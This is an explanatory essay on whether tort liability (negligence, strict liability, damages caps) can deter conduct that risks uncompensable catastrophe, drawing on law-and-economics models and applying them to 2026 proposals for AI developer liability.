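# Can tort liability deter conduct that risks uncompensable catastrophe?

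## How liability is supposed to deter, and when a harm cannot be compensated

Tort law is the part of private law that lets someone who has suffered harm sue whoever caused it and collect money for the loss. Most of it concerns ordinary events. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the examples of a car crash, a factory that pollutes its neighborhood and a drug with a bad side effect. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory that follows. A successful suit compensates the victim after the event. The prospect of being sued may also change how people behave beforehand, which economists call deterrence.

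Deterrence is a large part of the case for tort law, because lawsuits are a poor way of getting money to injured people. Shavell (2008), in a dictionary entry also titled *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the litigants' own time use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Accident insurance compensates people far more cheaply. If the threat of suits did nothing to prevent accidents, Shavell argues, a society would do better to drop liability and rely on insurance. So it matters a good deal whether that threat still deters a firm whose worst possible accident would cost more than the firm could pay.

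American lawmakers now face that question about the companies that build the most capable AI models. By October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents (programs that act on websites and other systems for a user) civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan had also drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a core dispute is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable precautions.

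### What a court requires before anyone pays

The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person or company being sued is the defendant. In most accident cases the plaintiff has to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and caused the injury through that failure. A driver who was texting is negligent, but one who was sober, attentive and within the speed limit usually is not, even if someone died.

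Courts apply the causation requirement fairly strictly. Shavell recounts a well-known case in which a tree fell on a speeding bus. Had the driver kept to the limit, the bus would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, yet the company was not held liable to its injured passengers. The result makes sense for deterrence because speeding does not make a falling tree any more likely to hit a bus, so excusing the company for this accident does not weaken its incentive to slow down.

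Under strict liability, the plaintiff still has to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm, but the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule mainly to activities they class as abnormally dangerous, which are uncommon and can do great harm even when done carefully. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as standard examples, and he wants courts to put frontier AI development in the same class. *Your AI Breaks It?* sets out his proposal for general readers. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to adopt this classification under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

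A defendant who loses owes compensatory damages, which aim to put the plaintiff back where they would have been without the injury, as far as money can. They cover medical bills, lost earnings and damaged property, and often pain and other losses that have no market price. A court can price a wrecked car from what similar cars sell for, but it has nothing comparable to go on for a disabling injury or, in one of Shavell's examples, a family photo album. Awards for a death tend to track the earnings the person would have had, which makes them low for children and the elderly and, Shavell notes, too low to deter properly. Courts impose punitive damages on top of compensatory damages for conduct well outside what is acceptable.

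### Why a firm that must pay takes care

Suppose a firm stores a toxic chemical beside a town. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a leak that would cause $10 million of damage to the neighbors. The expected harm, probability times size, is $100,000 a year. If no law makes the firm pay for leaks, its owners have no financial reason to spend anything on preventing them.

If the firm must pay in full for the harm it does to the town, the expected harm of $100,000 a year becomes a cost like rent or wages, which the firm can look for ways to cut. An alarm system costs $30,000 a year and reduces the chance of a leak to 1 in 500, which lowers the expected payment to $20,000. The firm buys the alarm because it saves $80,000. A containment wall would remove the remaining risk for another $40,000 a year, but the firm doesn't build it because it would save only $20,000.

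Economists also count the firm's refusal to build the wall as a success. The town and the firm together bear $100,000 a year with no precautions, $50,000 with the alarm alone, and $70,000 with both the alarm and the wall. A firm that pays for the harm it does will therefore tend to choose the combination with the lowest total cost, without any official needing to know about alarms or walls. Under negligence, the firm would also install the alarm, because a court would treat its absence as a lack of reasonable care and the firm saves money by avoiding liability. The two rules give the firm different incentives, however, when it decides whether to store the chemical there at all.

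Liability insurance need not remove a firm's incentive to take care. An insurer that can observe a firm's precautions will charge a lower premium if the firm has an alarm, so the firm still gains from installing one. Insurers that cannot observe precautions usually sell only partial cover, because a fully insured firm would have little to gain from taking care.

Deterrence depends on the firm expecting to pay close to the full cost of the harm. If it expects to pay only $2 million of the $10 million, the alarm saves it $16,000 a year but still costs $30,000, so the firm doesn't buy it.

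### Liability compared with regulation

The obvious alternative to liability is safety regulation, under which the state tells firms in advance what they must do and penalizes them for disobeying, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The standard comparison of the two is Shavell (1983), *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. It compares them on four criteria: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

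Differences in knowledge usually favor liability over regulation, because the owner of a plant generally knows it better than a regulator does, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the owner. A regulator who writes one rule for a hundred plants cannot see the circumstances of each, so a rule that fits the average plant is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. But an agency may have evidence that a substance is toxic while the firms handling it underestimate the danger. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), shows how a mandatory standard can correct for that. Negligence shares some of the regulator's weakness, because a court has to work out how much care was right, while under strict liability it only has to measure the harm.

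Inability to pay and escape from suit both favor regulation because they make a firm's expected liability smaller than the harm it may cause. A chemical firm with $2 million in assets will treat a $10 million leak as a $2 million loss. So will a firm that could pay in full but expects victims to trace a leak back to it only one time in five. In Shavell's model, which combines the two problems, a firm chooses its precautions as if the harm were q × min(h, y), where h is the true harm, y is the firm's assets and q is the chance that anyone sues. Escape from suit is common with pollution and disease, where the source is hard to trace or the damage is spread thinly across many people.

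Courts can correct for a low q by raising damages. If firms are held liable for one leak in five, damages of five times the harm make the expected payment equal to the harm. Raising damages does not correct for a low y, because a firm that has already run out of money cannot pay any more.

Administrative costs tend to favor liability over regulation, even though the tort system spends a dollar for every dollar it delivers in compensation. This is because courts and lawyers act only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to visit every plant every year to prevent one leak. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 chapter from the US National Academies, concludes from this that tort is more effective for very unlikely events, and that regulation is better where the companies causing injuries are too poor to pay for them.

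Those two pieces of advice conflict when the harm is a catastrophe. Employing inspectors to prevent a disaster that might happen once in ten thousand years seems wasteful, but no firm could pay for the harm if it happened. Shavell concluded in the 1984 article that existing practice was broadly sensible, with liability mainly governing everyday accidents and direct constraint used for significant hazards to health or the environment.

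Firms can face both regulation and liability, and in the companion model that is often the best arrangement. Every firm must meet a minimum standard and pay for the harm it does. Firms that pose more than a small risk then exceed the minimum to reduce their expected liability, so the regulator can set it lower than it otherwise would and spare safer firms unnecessary expense. This holds only while the threat of liability is strong enough. Once assets or the chance of suit fall far enough, no firm does more than the standard requires, and adding liability to regulation changes nothing. For an industry that could cause a catastrophe, the value of adding liability therefore depends largely on how far the threat has weakened, which is partly a factual question about particular companies and their balance sheets.

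AI policy scholars have already had a version of this argument. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave tort law a subsidiary role, mostly filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil relies heavily on the knowledge test, arguing that nobody yet knows which rules would make an advanced AI system safe and that developers are better placed than any agency to find out.

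### Three ways a harm can be uncompensable

A harm can be uncompensable for quite different reasons, and Weil's essay for general readers touches on three of them.

The most common reason a harm cannot be compensated is that it exceeds the firm's assets and insurance. Weil's example is an AI system that kills a million people. Even if a court valued each life at only $1 million, damages would total $1 trillion. Victims would divide whatever the company and its insurers had and bear the rest of the loss themselves. The prospect of losing everything still deters the company to some extent. But it would lose the same amount whether it killed one million people or ten million, so it has no financial reason to spend money on making the larger disaster less likely than the smaller one.

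A harm can also leave nobody able to claim compensation. Human extinction is the clearest case. No plaintiff would remain, so the company's expected payment for this outcome is zero, however wealthy it is. Liability for extinction therefore provides no deterrence, whereas the prospect of a firm's bankruptcy only weakens it.

A harm can also be impossible to compensate because it destroys the courts. Suppose most people survive an engineered epidemic, but it brings down the government of the country where the responsible company has its assets. The survivors would have good claims, and the company might even have money, but there would be no judge to hear the case and no officer to seize the money.

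These obstacles to compensation need to be distinguished because a measure that addresses one may not address another. Compulsory insurance or a claim on shareholders' own wealth would raise the sum available after a million deaths, but neither would make compensation possible after human extinction or the collapse of the state.

How much this matters depends on how much of the risk comes from uncompensable harms. Weil says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that they account for most of the expected harm from AI. This is plausible because very large losses can dominate expected harm even when they are very unlikely. A 1 in 10 chance of a $100 million accident is $10 million of expected harm, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is $100 million. Nobody has good figures for AI, but if the real ones are similar, ordinary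 damages address only the smaller part of the risk.

In 2024 the AI developer Anthropic objected to a California bill on frontier AI and asked lawmakers to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Weil agreed with much of this but pointed out that no company could be held responsible after human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive had himself signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

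### What deterrence needs

The chemical firm bought its alarm because of several conditions that the example assumed. The sections below test these conditions one by one against models, court doctrine, industrial disasters and the finances of AI developers.

1. Someone can judge the risk. The firm needs a rough idea of how likely the disaster is and what would make it less likely, and under negligence a court has to be able to say afterwards which precautions were worth taking.
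2. The payer can pay, out of its own assets or through an insurer.
3. The people who decide feel the cost. A judgment falls on the company, and by the time it arrives the managers who took the risk may have left with their bonuses.
4. Rivals do not cancel the effect. If a careful firm slows down and a careless competitor takes its place, the public may be no safer.
5. Someone can sue, which takes a living person with an injury of a kind that the law recognizes.
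6. A court is there to hear the case, with enough of a state behind it to collect the money.

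## Care and activity under negligence and strict liability

Economists would call the chemical firm's alarm part of its care level, and how much of the chemical it keeps beside the town, if any, its activity level. For a driver, speed and attention are care, while the number of miles driven is activity. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that both rules lead injurers to take proper care, but only strict liability leads them to the right amount of activity. The result holds for injurers who can pay whatever a court awards, and we assume for now that every firm can.

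### Why both rules produce proper care

Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and H the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is x + p(x)H, the spending on care plus the expected harm. Let x* be the spending that minimizes this total. At x*, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by only a dollar.

Under strict liability the firm pays for its precautions and for any harm, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)H. It chooses x* because x* minimizes that cost.

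Suppose courts applying the negligence rule treat x* as reasonable care. A firm that spends less than x* must also pay for the harm it causes, so its expected cost is at least x* + p(x*)H. A firm that spends x* or more is not liable and pays only for its care. The firm therefore also chooses x*.

Some expected harm, p(x*)H, remains even at x*. The firm pays for it under strict liability, and the victims bear it under negligence. This difference affects how much activity the firm undertakes but not how carefully it operates. Each extra unit of activity costs society x* + p(x*)H, but a careful firm under negligence pays only x*. In Shavell's example, careful drivers who owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit will go for a drive "on a mere whim".

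### Three test campaigns

A hypothetical company could run up to three test campaigns of a hazardous new system. Each campaign has a 3% chance of causing $2 billion of harm to strangers if the company takes no care, and a 1% chance if it spends $10 million on care. Care reduces a campaign's expected harm from $60 million to $20 million, so it is well worth the $10 million. The campaigns are worth $50 million, $35 million and $20 million to the company before the cost of care.

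Under negligence, a careful company pays $10 million per campaign and runs all three, because even the last, worth $20 million, leaves it $10 million ahead. But each careful campaign costs society $30 million, including the remaining expected harm. Under strict liability, the company bears that full cost, so it runs only the first two campaigns, which is the efficient number.

| Rule | Care | Campaigns | Company's expected profit | Expected harm to others | Net benefit to society |
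|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 3 | $105 million | $180 million | −$75 million |
| Negligence | Yes | 3 | $75 million | $60 million | $15 million |
| Strict liability | Yes | 2 | $25 million | $40 million (company pays) | $25 million |

With these numbers, moving from no liability to negligence gains society $90 million, and moving from negligence to strict liability gains only another $10 million. Ryan Calo made a similar point about AI to Axios, saying that negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

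Suppose instead that care helped less, and the same $10 million reduced the probability only from 3% to 2.4%. Care would still be worth buying, because it would remove $12 million of expected harm. But a careful campaign would now cost society $58 million, more than any of the three is worth. A company under strict liability would run none of them. Under negligence it would run all three carefully, and society would lose $69 million, only $6 million less than with no liability.

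The case for strict liability is strongest when the available precautions leave most of the danger in place and the main decision is whether to go ahead. Frontier AI may be like this, though nobody has the data to show it. Suppose a developer runs every test that a court could reasonably expect and then trains a more capable model. Under negligence, it would owe nothing for harm that those tests could not have prevented, so it would have no financial reason to weigh that harm when deciding whether to train or release the model, or how many customers to serve.

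The same distortion affects customers through prices. In Shavell's model, careful taxi drivers under negligence set fares that don't include the harm to the pedestrians they will injure, so people take too many rides. Strict liability raises the fare by the expected harm. This matters most when the victims are strangers, because passengers have no self-interested reason to avoid a service that endangers someone else.

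Customers at risk from a product can partly protect themselves by refusing to buy it, if they know how dangerous it is. Shavell argues that under strict liability they don't need to know, since the seller will compensate them for any loss. But he notes in a footnote that this holds only for losses that money can compensate. A restaurant customer who underestimates the risk of fatal food poisoning will still eat out too often, because nobody can compensate the customer for dying.

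### Three replies

A court can sometimes treat the activity itself as negligent. The Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, applies to skipping a campaign as well as to buying a safety device. In the first version of the example, skipping the third campaign would cost the company $10 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm to others. A court that knew this would find the company negligent for running that campaign. Skipping the second would cost $25 million and prevent the same expected harm, so the court would not find the company negligent for running it. If courts applied the negligence rule perfectly, it would also lead the company to run the efficient number of campaigns.

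However, the court would have to know what each campaign was worth, which is much harder to establish than whether the company ran a standard test. The company also has every reason to overstate that value. Plaintiffs suing AI companies would probably do better to challenge a release than a training run. Calo lists release, testing, monitoring and safeguards among the things a plaintiff could call negligent, and a jury can judge whether a company should have waited another month before release. But to decide whether the company should have built the model at all, the jury would have to value the whole technology.

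Another reply is that strict liability also discourages activity whose benefits go to other people. Suppose the third campaign, besides earning the company $20 million, would give outside researchers knowledge worth $15 million for which they pay nothing. Its total value is then $35 million, more than the $30 million it costs. The company still drops it under strict liability but runs it under negligence. Negligence gives the better result here because the company ignores some of the harm to others, which offsets its ignoring the benefit to researchers.

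This objection is serious for a technology with large benefits that its makers can't charge for, but it supports subsidizing those benefits more than it supports negligence. Excusing a careful firm from liability for residual harm also works as a subsidy, but one that grows with the danger of the activity, regardless of how much good it does. In the example, the exemption is worth $20 million per campaign, whether or not outsiders benefit.

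The third reply is that victims, such as pedestrians, also choose how carefully to cross the road and how far to walk. Under negligence, pedestrians bear the harm that careful drivers cause, so they have a reason to walk less. Under strict liability with a defense for cases where the victim was careless, they cross carefully but walk too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity, and a rule that only moves the loss from one side to the other cannot make both bear all of it.

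This reply has little force for many catastrophes. People can't do much about an engineered epidemic or a power grid failure, short of precautions nobody would expect of them. The reply has more force for hacking by AI agents, where the victim may be a company that left a known flaw unrepaired. Strict liability can deal with this by still letting defendants argue that the victim was careless. But it would not deal with a company that moves too many of its operations online.

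### Dangerous activities that everyone does

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, agrees that American courts should reserve strict liability for dangerous activities, but wants them to stop requiring that the activity also be uncommon. Suppose one person in a town does something so dangerous to the neighbors that the law should make that person pay for all the harm. If many people take up the same activity, the case for making each of them pay is just as good, and the total harm is larger. But because the activity is now common, the law exempts them all from strict liability.

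The exemption is wide. In some cases, courts have treated operating a dam, storing petroleum and transporting hazardous substances as common activities. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, allows a court to call an activity common even if only one company carries it out, provided it is pervasive in the community, as a gas network is. Shavell found no other country with this exemption. By his account, the advisers who prepared the first *Restatement* in 1938 invented it.

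Shavell has two reasons for thinking strict liability reduces risk better than negligence. It gives injurers a reason to limit their level of activity, and courts applying negligence can enforce only the precautions they can observe. A construction firm might keep using an old crane because it expects that nobody could prove it needed a new one, whereas a firm that pays for every crane accident has a reason to replace it. This weakens the result above that the two rules lead to equal care, since that result assumes the court knows x*. Shavell is not persuaded by the worry that strict liability would discourage useful activities. He also thinks negligence's advantage in controlling victims' conduct usually matters less than strict liability's advantage in controlling injurers.

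His proposal would remove one obstacle to strict liability for AI developers. Only a few companies train frontier models, but so many people use them that a court could call the activity pervasive, as with a gas network, and apply negligence. If courts dropped the requirement that the activity be uncommon, the parties would argue only about how dangerous it is.

### How much fault the 2026 proposals require

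Without new legislation, negligence is likely to govern most claims by strangers against AI developers. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland also reports that courts have few precedents on how careful developers must be.

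The July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, goes furthest toward strict liability. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". It covers harms that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or against its design. The bill declares "the development, training, and release" of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, so a court would not have to decide whether the activity was common. This wording also addresses the activity level directly, because developers would be liable for building and releasing the model, however carefully they did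 so.

The institute's bill is a template and has no force until a legislature enacts a version of it. It would not make deployers or ordinary users liable, so developers would have to pass the expected cost on through their prices, as the taxi drivers do. A company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run the model) for free can't do this because it has no customers to charge, yet it would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release. The reply about benefits that go to others is therefore strongest for open releases.

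Rhode Island's S0358 would judge the model's conduct rather than the developer's. According to *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* in AI Frontiers, a developer would owe damages to an injured non-user if a human who acted as the AI did would have been negligent or acted intentionally. Developers could be liable despite taking considerable care, so they would bear much of the residual harm. Victims would still bear the harm if the model behaved as a careful person would have. The bill was pending in the state's Senate Judiciary Committee when AI Frontiers wrote about it.

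Two federal proposals are still discussion drafts. Trahan released one of them, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. A law can make suits by third parties easier by dropping the fault requirement or by making fault easier to prove, but only dropping the requirement would give a careful developer a reason to reduce its activity.

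According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026), the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that nobody at the company meant any harm. The Act would change their activity level only if they also could not escape liability by proving reasonable care. As of December 4, 2026, the draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs 2026).

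Illinois's SB 3444 would move the law the other way. It would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, as Tech Newsday reported in *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Negligence alone would not make such a developer liable. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of 100 people and $1 billion of property damage, close to the thresholds in the institute's model bill, which would remove the need to prove fault. In April 2026, the Illinois bill had not yet become law, and OpenAI was supporting it. The bill would lapse if Congress passed overlapping legislation.

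Under the Illinois standard, the company in the example would pay nothing for its third campaign and might pay nothing for skipping the $10 million of care. A court could well find it reckless to refuse a precaution that the company knew would remove $40 million of expected harm. But recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so a company that never measured the risk would be better off than one that measured it and did nothing. The duty to publish safety reports reduces this advantage to the extent that the reports must cover the risk in question.

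## Negligence when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

The company with three test campaigns knew that care would cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. Nobody has figures like that for a frontier AI model. Under negligence, this is a problem for the court as well as the company, because whether a precaution was worth taking depends on how likely the harm was.

### The Hand formula and its break-even point

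The usual statement of the negligence test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (2d Cir. 1947), a federal appeals decision about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether B is less than P times L, where B is the burden of adequate precautions, P is the probability of injury and L is the size of the loss.

Hand did not say whether P times L meant all the expected harm or only the part that a given precaution would remove. In *The Big One*, the law professor Edward Parson (2007) discusses this ambiguity and credits Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, with showing that the second reading leads firms to take the efficient amount of care. Economists therefore apply the formula at the margin, one precaution at a time.

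Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and would halve the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If that probability is p, the precaution reduces expected harm by p/2 × $10 trillion, which exceeds $500 million only when p is above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. A court that mistakenly compared the cost with the total expected harm, instead of the reduction, would set the threshold at 0.005%. A second precaution that also cost $500 million and halved the remaining probability would be worth taking only if p were above 0.02%.

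Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can fall on either side of such a threshold. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave about 2%. Those figures cover all AI for the rest of the century. If one model accounted for a thousandth of that risk, its share would be 0.012% by the specialists' estimate and 0.002% by the superforecasters', and only the first would justify the precaution. If it accounted for a hundredth, both would. Killing a tenth of humanity would also cause a loss far greater than $10 trillion, which lowers the threshold. Each side in a lawsuit could find a respectable expert to support the share and the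 loss that suited it.

### What courts look at

Hand did not assign numbers to P, L or B. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours when it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to report the leak. The Second Circuit held that it was fair to expect the owner to keep an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, and reduced the owner's recovery.

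In a negligence case, one side generally names a precaution that the other didn't take, and the court considers whether a reasonable person would have taken it. The court considers whether the danger was foreseeable, as the danger from carelessly handled mooring lines was in a crowded wartime harbor. It also considers custom, without treating it as decisive. Hand cited an 1843 decision that held a schooner's owners liable for leaving no one aboard, although leaving vessels unattended was the custom of the harbor. Experts testify about what people in the business knew at the time and whether the precaution would have worked.

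Foreseeability is easier for plaintiffs to prove against AI developers than it might seem, because some developers have warned publicly about catastrophe and could hardly call the general danger unforeseeable. These developers could still argue that nobody foresaw the particular way the harm came about.

Courts can judge negligence without a figure for P when the precaution is cheap. If halving the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe cost only $1 million, the precaution would be justified whenever P exceeded 1 in 5 million, and nearly every serious estimate is higher than that. The missing probability matters most for expensive precautions, such as holding back a finished model for a year.

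### Judging after the event

Jurors are supposed to judge a defendant by what it knew before the accident, which is difficult when they already know the outcome. To measure the difficulty, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour tape with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. An operator on duty through the winter could raise the bridge if ice or debris dammed the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the researchers told participants to favor having an operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

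One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator, and only 6 of 25 members (24%) would have hired one. A second group heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable. A third group heard the trial with a warning about hindsight and an instruction to consider other possible outcomes, and 14 of 25 (56%) still held the city liable.

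The gap is large, but the participants were students deciding alone, and the tape omitted the usual instruction that the plaintiff carries the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that this omission may have exaggerated the effect. Later experiments found effects in the same direction. Bigus and Georgiou cite studies from 1998 and 2021 in which people who knew the outcome judged it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent.

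Some of the shift may be sound reasoning. The Columbia Law Review article *Hindsight Evidence* criticizes courts for failing to consider systematically that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. Suppose two equally credible witnesses put the yearly chance of a flood at 2% and 20%, so that a juror's average estimate is 11%. A flood in the first winter is ten times as likely if the second witness is right, so after one occurs the juror should raise that estimate to about 18%. But this helps a plaintiff only if the city could have known before the flood which witness to believe.

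Hindsight bias probably makes firms spend too much on preventing ordinary accidents because they expect harsh juries, as Kamin and Rachlinski conclude. It could have the opposite effect on catastrophic risk. When a small accident might have become a catastrophe, the jury knows that it did not. If knowing an outcome makes it look more likely, the jury may underestimate how likely the catastrophe was. This is an inference from the research, and the drawbridge experiment did not test it.

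### Inferring a probability from spending

Some disasters recur often enough for their probability to be estimated. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 deaths a year, which can be weighed against the yearly cost of warnings. For disasters with no such record, Posner had proposed in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) dividing what society spends each year on prevention by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability that would justify the spending. In a 2005 talk reported by the magazine *Reason*, he divided $2 billion of federal spending by the $1 quadrillion loss from a bioterrorist attack, which gave a probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner thought the real probability was much higher, so the government was spending too little.

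Posner's most striking example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into a small, dense ball of strange matter. Posner valued that loss at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for people never born, at only $50,000 a life. He counted no spending on avoiding the disaster, so the implied probability was zero. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, he then found that the collider was worth $400 million more than it cost if the risk was ignored. A 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year for ten years reduced that by about $500 million, leaving a net loss of $100 million.

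The result depends heavily on the assumed probability, which Posner picked from between two safety reviews' upper limits. Using the limit of 1 in 500 million a year from the review at CERN, the European physics laboratory, Parson calculates that the risk costs only $10 million, which makes the collider look worthwhile again. Parson also objects that the backwards method compares total spending with total risk. If no available measure would reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is nothing, however likely the disaster.

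Physicists also objected to treating a strangelet disaster as a rare event that would eventually happen, like a lottery win. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, explains that if the laws of nature rule out such a disaster, the collider could run forever without harm, so the odds describe what physicists could not exclude. The odds still cannot be dismissed. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), by the physicist Adrian Kent, criticizes the reassurance that people drew from a bound of 2 in 100 million, which permits an expected 120 deaths in a population of 6 billion.

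A low estimate of the chance of disaster is also reliable only if the argument behind it is right. *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (Schneier, 2009) quotes a paper that makes this point about the colliders. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a mistake. If the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000 given a mistake, the overall chance is about 1 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Safety arguments for AI models rest on much less settled science than particle physics, so the possibility of a mistake should matter more for them.

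Posner's method therefore still requires a probability estimate to compare with the implied figure. It could be useful against a defendant that has published one. A developer that spends $100 million a year guarding against a $10 trillion loss is acting as if the yearly chance of that loss were about 0.001%. If it has reported a chance of 0.1%, it would need to explain the difference.

### When the worst cases dominate the sum

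The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some risks, an unknown probability is only part of the problem. Suppose a company faces a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion loss and a 0.04% chance of a $10 trillion loss. These add $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion to the expected harm. If the pattern continues, each more extreme case adds more than the one before, so the total depends on where the calculation stops. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

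Weitzman expects fat tails because past data contain little information about events outside past experience. An analyst who is unsure how widely outcomes vary has to average over the possibilities, which raises the probability of extremes. In the "dismal theorem" from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009), the probability of a disaster falls fairly slowly as the disaster gets bigger, while the welfare value of the lost consumption grows exponentially. As the value that people put on civilization's survival rises without limit, so does the amount they should give up today to have a little more consumption in the future. Capping the damage makes that amount finite, but it then depends on the cap.

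William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the theorem's assumptions were too special to overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The theorem requires a welfare function that falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that a society with that function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues worked out which welfare functions avoid the problem. Nordhaus also noticed that the theorem includes no policy choice, and if nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they make no difference to what anyone should do.

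A court can ignore the infinite version, because damages are sums of money and judges do not use these welfare functions. It still faces the smaller problem that expected harm depends on the largest loss counted. In the example above, a company's expert who counted losses up to $1 trillion would report $3 billion of expected harm, and a plaintiff's expert who counted them up to $10 trillion would report $7 billion. Nordhaus's point about policy helps here, because the Hand formula, applied at the margin, counts only the harm that the precaution would have prevented. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence that the extreme cases are possible and that a safeguard works against them.

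### Reducing grave risks as far as feasible

The law professor Gregory Keating would stop balancing costs against expected harm for the gravest risks. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), he argues that people who expose others to a significant risk of death or devastating injury should reduce it as far as they can without making the activity unviable. Under this standard, a developer that could afford the $500 million precaution would have to take it if the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, and perhaps even if it was 0.005%.

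American workplace law works in a similar way. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld limits on cotton dust in textile mills, holding that the statute required protection to the extent feasible and did not call for a cost-benefit test. A year earlier, in a case about benzene, four justices had said that the workplace safety agency must first find the risk significant. They suggested that a one in a billion chance of death clearly was not significant, and that a one in a thousand chance might well be. So the feasibility standard still requires a rough estimate of probability. This is easier to meet than a demand for a precise estimate, since experts who disagree by a factor of ten may agree that a risk is significant.

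This standard sometimes requires precautions that cost more than the expected harm they prevent. At a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, the precaution would cost $500 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm, and that money could save more lives elsewhere. The standard also lets a company continue an activity once it has taken every feasible precaution, so it does little if the only effective precaution is not to build the model. It is not part of general negligence law, so a plaintiff would have to persuade a court to adopt it.

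### Whether strict liability avoids the estimate

Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to estimate P, only measure the harm. But a company responds to the threat of liability according to its own estimate of the risk. If the true chance is 0.1% and the company believes it is 0.001%, the company will skip the $500 million precaution under strict liability too.

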